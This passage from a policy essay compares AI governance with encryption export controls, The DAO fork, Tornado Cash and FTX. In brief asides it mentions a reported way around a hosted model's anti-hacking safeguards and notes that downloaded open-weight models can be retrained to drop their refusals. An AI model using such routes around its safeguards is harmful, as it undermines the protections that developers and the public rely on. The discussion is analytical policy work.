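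Catastrophes create a different problem, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. A developer that considers only its own losses won't spend $200 million a year to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent five times as much expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover the full amount. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers would pay for the risk while they can still afford to.

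Courts can also order a company to change its conduct before the worst harms occur. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states' demands include restricting OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge who granted this would have to decide whether OpenAI had met the condition, and nobody yet has a test that could show whether it had.

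## Encryption export controls: a restriction that did not hold

The Clinton administration wanted governments to leave the internet mostly alone, but it made an exception for encryption. Until 2000, American companies generally needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and for much of that time the law treated it as a weapon.

### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can read it. Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* gives the examples of a WhatsApp message and the card details you send to an online shop. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try every key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second would try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so with a 128-bit key the same computer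 would need about 10²⁵ years.

Dasgupta (2026) explains in *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* that in the simplest encryption systems, one key both locks and unlocks the message, like a house key. The sender has to get a copy of the key to the recipient without anyone intercepting it. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, removes this problem by giving each person two linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with your public key, but only your private key will unlock it, so people can communicate secretly without meeting first.

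This worried the NSA, which relied on reading foreign messages. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. The NSA then warned the organisers of a conference that they might be breaking arms export rules. After bad press and congressional hearings, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of new research.

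The agreement didn't cover what companies could sell. The government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. It exempted "key escrow" products, in which somebody keeps a spare key for the authorities.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people send email that the government couldn't read. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. According to Foster in *The Gutenberg Loophole*, federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, which could have meant five years in prison and a million-dollar fine.

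The rules restricted exports of software, but the First Amendment protected exports of books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a hardcover, in a typeface that was easy to scan. An engineer in Helsinki could buy the book, scan it and have a working copy of the program. The government dropped its investigation of Zimmermann in early 1996. Foster credits the book, but prosecutors didn't explain their decision, and they would also have had trouble proving that Zimmermann personally sent the program abroad.

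The government had meanwhile tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications on telephones and other equipment using a method developed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. The chip attached a block of data to every call, which police with legal authority could use with the two halves of the key to decrypt the conversation.

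According to Mondaq's *From Clipper Chips To Claude*, critics mainly objected that criminals or spies might find a way to use the same back door. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a different flaw. Before accepting a call, the receiving chip checked the block of data that police needed for access, using a code with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then go through with strong encryption, but the block would be useless to the police. A careful criminal could thus avoid the back door that everyone else had to live with. By 1996 the project was effectively dead.

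The third dispute went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a young digital rights group. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore never produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code. The EFF's Richman (2026) looks back on the case in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*.

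Official support for the controls was also weakening. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed its disadvantages. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In January 2000 the department let companies sell retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a technical review. People who made their source code freely available only had to notify the government.

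### Why the controls failed

Encryption software costs almost nothing to copy. A smuggler whose crate of rifles is seized at customs has fewer rifles, but someone who emails a program abroad still has it, and the recipient can send it to a thousand others.

Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. The mathematics of public-key encryption had been in print since the 1970s, and companies in countries with looser rules sold products based on it. Vermeer cites some evidence that American software firms lost significant business to these companies. In October 2000 the US government chose a method designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

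Free copying and foreign competition made the controls less useful, while growing demand for encryption made them more harmful. Few people have a legitimate use for a missile, but by the mid-1990s banks, hospitals and online shops all needed encryption. Companies that might once have accepted restrictions for the sake of national security now had much to lose. The First Amendment cases then made the rules legally risky to enforce, at least against people who published code.

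Still, the government had a better case for the controls than this outcome suggests. Police and intelligence agencies do stop serious crimes by reading messages, and officials knew that they could keep strong encryption out of the products most people used, even if they couldn't keep it from everyone. If 95 of every 100 surveillance targets used whatever encryption came with their software and the other five looked for something better, restricting mass-market products would keep the messages of those 95 readable. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world.

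However, the five in 100 who looked for stronger encryption were probably the people whose messages the agencies most wanted to read. The other 95 included many ordinary people who relied on the same weak software to protect their bank details. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers.

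### The weak keys that stayed behind

Companies wanted to sell one product everywhere, so they built software that could use either strong or "export-grade" encryption. When a browser connected to a website, the two compared the methods they supported and chose one. Engineers left the weak option in place after 2000 because nobody seemed to be using it, and removing it might have cut off users with old computers.

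In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as the wifi in a café, could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. Many websites still agreed to this, and a bug in several popular browsers caused those browsers to accept the weak key. The 1990s rules had limited such keys to 512 bits, and by 2015 anyone could break one in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. The attacker could then read or change traffic between the user and the website.

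Two months later, another team published Logjam, an attack that exploited a weakness in the rules for setting up a connection rather than a browser bug. It forced computers to use weak numbers when agreeing on a shared key. Many websites used the same few numbers, so an attacker could do most of the computation once for each number and then break individual connections quickly.

Some of the websites exposed to these attacks belonged to the US government. Users had no sign that anything was wrong, and many had been children when the restrictions ended. The problem continued after 2015. Vermeer notes that in 2023 researchers found flaws linked to export-grade encryption in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries.

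A similar mistake in AI would be to require developers to build in hidden access or to weaken a product's security for foreign customers. Limiting who may use an otherwise sound model doesn't create this danger.

### What RAND and Steven Sinofsky concluded

Vermeer's study, which also covers nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, calls encryption a cautionary tale. It advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights (a model's trained parameters). Such a plan may also create a conflict between national security and the economy, as the encryption rules did. Vermeer thinks the early controls worked because the NSA had reached an understanding with researchers, and failed once companies felt excluded from decisions.

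But Vermeer doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone, and notes that the security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people now discuss for AI. If dangerous models need scarce hardware that officials can monitor, Vermeer suggests using nuclear controls as a model. If people can eventually make such models on ordinary computers, Vermeer expects standards agreed among researchers, as in genetic engineering, to work better than aggressive restrictions.

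Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, is more sceptical of government control. The subtitle of his September 2026 essay in *Hardcore Software* describes a history of the US government controlling technology "coupled with abuse of that technology", with encryption as an example. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, summarises the essay as a story of repeated attempts to control a core technology, followed by abuse of the controls. Neely adds that rules written before people agree on what can go wrong tend to lock in the wrong fix. In July, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*, had discussed whether existing laws already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI.

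Export-grade encryption supports the point that a bad fix can become locked in, since the weak keys outlasted the rule by 15 years. It is weaker evidence against controlling AI in general, because only some of what "AI" covers is as easy to copy as PGP.

### Weights, hosted models and chips

| | Encryption code in the 1990s | Published model weights | A model on its developer's computers | Advanced AI chips |
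|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes | Yes | No, unless somebody steals the weights | No |
| Can foreign customers get something similar elsewhere? | Yes | Yes | Often, but usually not as good | Only to a limited extent |
| Do many people have a legitimate use for it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does free-speech law protect it? | Probably, at least for source code | Undecided | Undecided | Probably not |

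Published model weights are the closest parallel in AI to encryption code, and many of the best open-weight models are foreign. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61 percent of the use among its top models. An American ban on publishing weights would leave all the foreign models available.

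The free-speech argument may be weaker for weights than it was for PGP. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, which is partly why the judge in Bernstein's case treated it as speech, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A trillion parameters, printed a thousand to a page, would also fill a billion pages, so MIT Press couldn't print them as a book, as it did with PGP's source code.

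The government's old argument for imperfect controls is also less convincing for AI. Each message the NSA could read was useful, even if other people had better encryption. If the danger is that one group will use a model to make a biological weapon, stopping 95 of 100 groups may not be enough. A delay can still help if defenders use it well, for example to repair software before a model that can attack it becomes widely available.

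Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so officials can count and restrict them, which they could never do with PGP. But a customer doesn't need to own a chip to use it. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China couldn't buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department posted a rule against such rentals and took the position that they had been illegal since 2023.

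Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale too, because China's models got closer to America's despite three years of tightening restrictions. That is a reasonable warning against expecting too much from the controls, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Chinese developers might have advanced faster with unlimited chips, and the rental gap had weakened the policy. Chip controls also have to work before training is finished. They can do little once the weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

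### The shutdown of June 2026

Most leading American developers keep their best models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. In June 2026 the government tested how far export law could apply to such a model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary model reviews, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves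 the country.

Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

The government feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use Anthropic's models, according to the letter described in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said this essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also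 find. If so, shutting down Fable would have made little difference to a foreign spy. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic was right.

The letter relied on two legal powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
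- Existing export regulations let officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Both require an export. Experts pointed out that customers reach AI models remotely, which the export regulations don't cover. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that officials had often sent private letters about chip sales to particular customers, but that an action this broad was unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models.

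No court ruled on any of this before the dispute ended. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back online in early July, according to Fortune (2026).

In the 1990s the government had established powers over exports but couldn't stop people from copying PGP. In June 2026 it could get a model switched off within hours, but its legal authority was doubtful. The order was also blunt, cutting off American customers to stop foreign ones. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Fortune that officials were right to act on an urgent risk but had found export control was the only tool they could use. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential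 regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

Even a good statute would not solve the problem of foreign open-weight models. On 16 July, a few weeks after the shutdown, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). If officials had found a similar danger in K3 after people had downloaded its weights, neither Lutnick nor Moonshot could have switched off the copies.

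## The DAO: software that nobody was supposed to be able to stop

Some cryptocurrency developers deliberately build software that nobody can switch off. In June 2016 a thief exploited one such program, an investment fund called The DAO, to steal money from it. Its users had a few weeks to decide whether to break their own rules to get the money back.

### A fund without managers

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They add transactions in batches called blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match and the other computers reject the altered copy. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Nick Szabo, who developed the idea in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which sells snacks without a shopkeeper.

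The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. In spring 2016 thousands of people paid in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. That was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence. In return they got tokens that let them vote on which projects The DAO should invest in. It had no board, and members agreed that the code set the terms.

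Members who disagreed with the others could "split" from the fund and take their share into a new child fund. But the contract sent the ether before it reduced the member's balance, so a member who repeated the request before the balance changed would be paid again. Similarly, if a bank clerk handed over money before recording the withdrawal, a customer with $100 in the account could ask for it 50 times before the clerk recorded anything and collect $5,000.

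On 17 June somebody did this to The DAO and took about $53 million, according to the computer science blog Hacking Distributed (2016). The thief couldn't spend it yet because, as Buterin's *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) explained that day, nobody could withdraw ether from a new child fund for about 27 days. The designers had meant this delay as time to set up the fund, so it was mostly luck that it also held up a thief. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the money, originally worth about $100 million, somewhere safer.

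### Accept the loss or rewrite the ledger

Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would lose between 30 and 100 percent of their money if the network did nothing. Buterin first proposed a milder remedy, a "soft fork" that would freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transaction. Miners, who add new blocks in return for fees and new ether, would refuse any transaction that took money out of the thief's fund.

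The freeze was due to start on 30 June, but two days before, Hacking Distributed showed that it would expose the whole network to attack. Miners normally charge for every step of a computation, even if the transaction fails. Under the freeze, they would have to run a program to find out whether it touched the stolen money, and discard it unpaid if it did. An attacker could therefore keep them busy with long computations at almost no cost. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) confirmed the problem on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development. The developers abandoned the freeze, an emergency repair they had written in less than two weeks.

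The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to the rules that takes effect only for people who install new software. At block 1,920,000, due around 20 July, the new software would move The DAO's ether to a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not decide alone. Ether holders would decide the default setting in the foundation's software by vote.

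More than 85 percent of the votes favoured the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022), but Buterin's *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) puts turnout at only 4.5 percent. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's ether, so the holders of about 4 percent of the currency endorsed the change.

The vote didn't bind anyone, since miners and users could still choose which software to run. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of miners had switched and that the fork had moved about 12 million ether. CoinDesk reported that investors had withdrawn 43 percent of the money within hours.

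Some people thought this defeated the point of a blockchain. DuPont (2020) recalls that critics called the fork a bailout, an unwelcome word among people who had joined with the 2008 financial crisis in mind. An essay in Vice argued that a community with no central authority to apply the law has a duty to intervene, though it acknowledged that earlier forks had fixed bugs but had never changed the history of transactions.

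A minority kept running the old software, and their version became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on whose ledger the thief kept the money. Its declaration of independence says that the blockchain "represents absolute truth". Anyone who had held ether before the fork now owned coins on both ledgers. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation to the new ledger. He also told users how to separate their two sets of coins, because an outsider could copy a payment from one ledger to the other.

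### Why the theft was reversible

The waiting period gave people time to argue, find the flaw in the freeze and write a replacement. If the thief had been able to sell the ether on 17 June, taking it back in July would have meant taking it from the buyers.

Ethereum was also less than a year old, and a few people could still coordinate its developers, exchanges and large miners. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a small, influential group, which everyone else ratified by adopting the fork. The recovery therefore depended on informal leaders that the network was not supposed to need.

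Most importantly, the stolen ether was only an entry in a shared ledger. The thief still had coins on the Classic ledger, but they were worth much less because most people had moved to the new ledger. The majority could take away most of the stolen ether's value without finding the thief or accessing his computer.

Even with such a ledger, people may not agree to change it. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a widely used smart contract and froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to others. Nobody had stolen the money or disputed who owned it, but a proposal to release it failed.

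On the day of the theft, Buterin had advised programmers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience and better tools, except in certain systems that the community could easily fork. The limit wouldn't prevent mistakes, but it would limit the losses from them. His essay on using simple, inflexible systems to regulate complex ones appeared on 4 July, less than three weeks after the theft had tested that idea.

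### Tornado Cash and its makers

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who knows your address can see your payments. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, hides the connection between payer and recipient. Users each put a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool. Later they withdraw it to a new address, using a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which. If there are 500 possible deposits, an observer with no other clues has a one in 500 chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from.

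This is useful both to thieves and to people who don't want strangers to see their salary. In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the main contracts, so they could no longer block a thief's deposit or shut down the pools.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Officials said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The website went offline and deposits fell, but the contracts kept running. Several users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law let the government block the property of foreign people and organisations, and the court held that a contract nobody can change or keep others from using isn't anyone's property. It left it to Congress to fix any gap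 in the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

The founders' lack of control over Tornado Cash helped to free the software from sanctions, but it did not protect them from prosecution. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The court held the makers responsible for how Tornado Cash worked, because they had designed it that way. Pertsev appealed.

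American prosecutors charged his co-founder Roman Storm with three counts of conspiracy. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a Manhattan jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, and Storm asked the judge to acquit him on all three.

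At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not rule on whether Roman Storm should be acquitted. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, the defence said that maintaining a legal service for ordinary people did not make Storm guilty of helping the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors replied that he had both helped the launderers and profited from them. The judge asked about end-of-year dates for a retrial, and Storm remained free on $2 million bail.

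Storm and his partners had given up control of the pools but kept working on the website through which most people reached them. A court can therefore judge Storm's continued work on the site without deciding whether publishing the code was a crime. This distinction is also useful for AI, because a company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model can still block a dangerous customer from its own service.

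But a law that punished developers only if they kept control of their software would reward them for giving it up. A company worried about lawsuits could publish a risky model, delete its own copy and say that it could no longer do anything. Making authors responsible for everything that users do would discourage people from publishing useful software, and courts have treated source code as speech. A lawyer at the Solana Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency group, objected that the case against Storm could make lawful work illegitimate once enough criminals used the result. It would be fairer to judge developers by what they knew, or should have found out, before they made the release irreversible.

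### Open weights have no ledger to rewrite

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, much as Ethereum's developers published a new ledger, but an attacker can keep the old model. The thief's old coins lost value when other people stopped accepting them, but an old model works just as well after everyone else has abandoned it.

The waiting period therefore has to come before release. A developer could run a model on its own computers for several months and publish the weights only if no one finds anything alarming. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and testers and users have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month. If the developer publishes immediately, any discovery will come too late. If it waits six months, the chance of discovering the ability before release is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent.

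Waiting to publish a model's weights delays the benefits of publication, and developers can still miss dangers that appear only once people have the weights. For example, a hosted model may refuse to help with an attack, but somebody who downloads it can retrain it to comply. During the wait, the developer should try to remove the safeguards itself, as an attacker would. Waiting helps little if nobody looks for problems. The DAO's 27 days were enough partly because hundreds of people were looking at the code, and even they nearly adopted a broken repair.

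Buterin's $10 million limit suggests that AI developers could also publish weaker models first and learn how people misuse them before releasing stronger ones. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can count the money in a contract but can't easily cap the damage a model might do.

Some proposed emergency powers would come too late for models whose weights have already been published. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed independent safety monitors inside AI companies and "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). For open-weight models, the monitors would matter more than the brakes, provided they could object before publication. The federal review would not provide that check, because it reportedly exempts open models.

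### The case for openness and decentralised control

Supporters of open models reply that keeping weights secret means trusting a few companies. Outside researchers can examine a published model's internals, retrain it and check its maker's claims. With a hosted model, they see only what the company allows and can lose access at any time, as researchers studying social media did. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine the weights, though a developer could give a few hundred outsiders access without publishing the weights.

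Openness also protects users from having a model shut off by someone else. When the government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access overnight. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its access. Keeping the weights secret rules out this protection, which for most present uses of AI probably matters more than the ability to recall a model.

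The broadest argument is that if one company or government controlled the most capable AI, its mistakes would affect everyone, and its leaders could use the system against their rivals or citizens. Many independent developers can check one another, and a fault in one model will not necessarily appear in the others. Open weights help smaller groups compete, although training a frontier model still takes more money than most of them have.

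Decentralised control has its own problems, and Buterin's *Notes* describes several that arise when coin holders vote. When few people vote, somebody with a small share of the coins can decide the result. Rich holders have more influence, and each ordinary holder's vote matters so little that a small bribe may be enough to buy it. An AI system governed by such votes could end up controlled by whoever bought the most coins.

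Buterin also doesn't trust fixed rules in code to prevent this. Bitcoin's rules limit the supply to 21 million coins. Programmers could obey that rule but add a second currency of 21 million coins and make the two interchangeable, which would double the real supply. The DAO had the same weakness, since its code permitted something its members never meant to allow. Buterin prefers to leave principles such as the supply limit to people, who can recognise a trick and refuse to install the update.

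In January 2025 he suggested a way to decentralise control of AI and still be able to stop it. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could withhold authorisation and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The authorisation would cover all the chips or none, so no country could exempt its own. Nobody has built this system, and governments would have to agree on it first.

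Publishing a model's weights spreads copies of the model and leaves nobody able to overrule the people who use them. On Ethereum, 85 percent of miners could overrule one thief, but if a million people download a model and one misuses it, the other 999,999 can't overrule that person.

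## The collapse of FTX, and proposals to supervise AI firms like financial firms

Most people who buy cryptocurrency never use a smart contract themselves. They open an account with an exchange, a company that takes their money, carries out their trades and looks after their coins. An exchange can misuse customers' money in the same ways that a dishonest bank or broker can. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, did so until it collapsed in November 2022.

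### How FTX lost its customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and controlled both. FTX had trouble opening bank accounts at first, so many customers sent their dollars to Alameda's accounts, and Alameda spent some of the money.

FTX's software also gave Alameda special treatment. If an ordinary customer's bets went badly, FTX closed them automatically before the losses exceeded the customer's collateral. Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, testified that its programmers exempted Alameda from this rule and let its balance fall below zero, eventually by up to $65 billion. Alameda could therefore borrow other customers' deposits without their knowledge. When cryptocurrency prices fell in mid-2022 and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars of FTX customers' money.

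On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX stopped paying them on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later.

John J. Ray III, a lawyer who had managed what was left of the energy company Enron after its accounting fraud, took over as FTX's chief executive. In a sworn statement on 17 November he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Managers approved payments by replying with emojis in an online chat, and Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted his messages automatically. Ray couldn't get a complete list of the group's bank accounts or employees. He later told Congress that the case was "old-fashioned embezzlement".

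Prager Metis, one of FTX's auditors, had approved the main exchange's accounts. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, alleged that Prager Metis had failed to understand the risk posed by FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, FTX's investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. The defence argued that customers would get their money back, but Kaplan replied that a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence.

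Most customers were due about 119 percent of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. Somebody with one bitcoin would get about $20,000. By the time payments began in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. The recovery also depended on some lucky investments, such as the $500 million FTX had put into Anthropic, a stake Ray's team sold for about $1.3 billion.

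Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried was one of the industry's best-known supporters of regulation. He testified to Congress and backed a bill that would have given much of the oversight of exchanges to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which is far smaller than the SEC. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations. After the bankruptcy, he told a Vox reporter that his support for regulation had been "just PR". Officials have to check what a company is doing whether or not an executive who asks for rules is sincere.

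Ordinary financial rules worked reasonably well in the parts of FTX where regulators enforced them. The CFTC supervised LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought. LedgerX had to keep customers' money separate from its own, and it stayed solvent. Japan had imposed similar rules after earlier thefts from exchanges, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money again from February 2023.

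### Why proof of reserves isn't enough

After the collapse, several rival exchanges published a "proof of reserves" to show that they still had their customers' coins. Anyone can look up how many coins a blockchain address holds, and the exchange can prove that it controls the address by signing a message with the address's private key. But customers also need to know how much the exchange owes.

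| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin it can show | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bitcoin it owes customers | 9,800 | 16,000 |
| Bitcoin it owes lenders | 0 | 2,000 |
| Left after paying everybody | 200 | −8,000 |

Both exchanges can publish the same proof of reserves. If all of B's customers ask for their bitcoin, B can pay out the first 10,000 but will then have nothing for the other 6,000 it owes, so customers who suspect a problem have good reason to withdraw before others do. B could also borrow 8,000 bitcoin, show 18,000, and return the loan the next day.

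The day before FTX's bankruptcy, its main company had about $900 million in assets it could easily sell and $9 billion in liabilities, according to a document obtained by the *Financial Times*. An accurate proof that it had the $900 million would not have helped, because it would not have shown the liabilities.

Some exchanges now also publish the total of their customers' balances, in a form that lets each customer check that theirs is included. This is an improvement only if customers check. Suppose an exchange leaves out 100 customers, and each has a 2 percent chance of checking. The chance that nobody notices is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A dishonest exchange could make detection less likely by leaving out people who haven't logged in for years. The total also doesn't include what the exchange owes to lenders.

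An AI developer's list of safeguards is similarly incomplete without a description of what the model can do. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests may be good enough for a model that can only repeat a chemistry textbook, but not for one that can design a weapon.

### Why banks mostly escaped

The cryptocurrency market lost about $2 trillion in value between November 2021 and the end of 2022. The crash did not cause a global banking crisis like the one American mortgage losses caused in 2008, mainly because banks owned very little cryptocurrency and had lent little money against it.

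Regulators had encouraged this separation. In November 2021 the agency that supervises America's national banks told them to get its agreement before starting most cryptocurrency business. An international standard completed in December 2022 went further. Banks normally need capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. The standard weights Bitcoin at 1,250 percent, so a bank with $100 of Bitcoin needs $100 of capital (8 percent of $1,250), enough to cover the loss of the whole investment without costing depositors anything.

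A few banks had also tied themselves to the industry by taking its deposits. Customers of Silvergate, a small Californian bank, withdrew more than $8 billion in the last quarter of 2022. The bank had to sell investments at a loss to pay them, and it closed in March 2023 after arranging to repay all its depositors. Signature Bank failed the same week, though regulators blamed its poor management more than cryptocurrency.

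Regulators can keep a risky product away from essential services without predicting exactly how it will fail. With AI, they could limit how far hospitals or power grids may depend on a new model. Such limits would do little to stop a model from attacking these systems from outside.

### Europe's rules and America's half of them

The European Union had been working on its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) since 2020. MiCA has applied to exchanges since December 2024, with a transition period for existing firms until July 2026. An exchange needs a licence from one member country, which lets it operate in all of them. It must keep customers' coins separate from its own, must not trade with them for its own benefit, and must identify and manage conflicts of interest. If it loses a customer's coins through its own fault, it owes the customer the coins' market value.

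Alameda's secret borrowing would have broken several of these rules. But FTX had also broken its own terms of service, so the rules' effect depends heavily on whether regulators check that companies follow them. Since a licence from one EU country is valid in all of them, companies have reason to apply where the checks are easiest. In 2025 the EU's securities authority examined how Malta had licensed one firm and found that the Maltese regulator should have been more thorough.

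The United States began with stablecoins. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, and it takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An issuer must hold at least one dollar in reserve for every dollar of stablecoins it has sold. The reserve can include cash, bank deposits and US government debt due within 93 days, but not the issuer's own tokens. Every month the issuer must publish a report of what the reserve contains and how many coins are in circulation. An accounting firm must examine the report, and the chief executive must certify it. If the issuer fails, coin holders have priority over other creditors.

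This is much better than proof of reserves because it compares what a company has with what it owes. But the reserve itself can still be at risk. In March 2023 Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion, about 8 percent of its reserve, in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. The GENIUS Act still allows issuers to keep reserves in bank deposits, though regulators can limit how much an issuer keeps at one bank.

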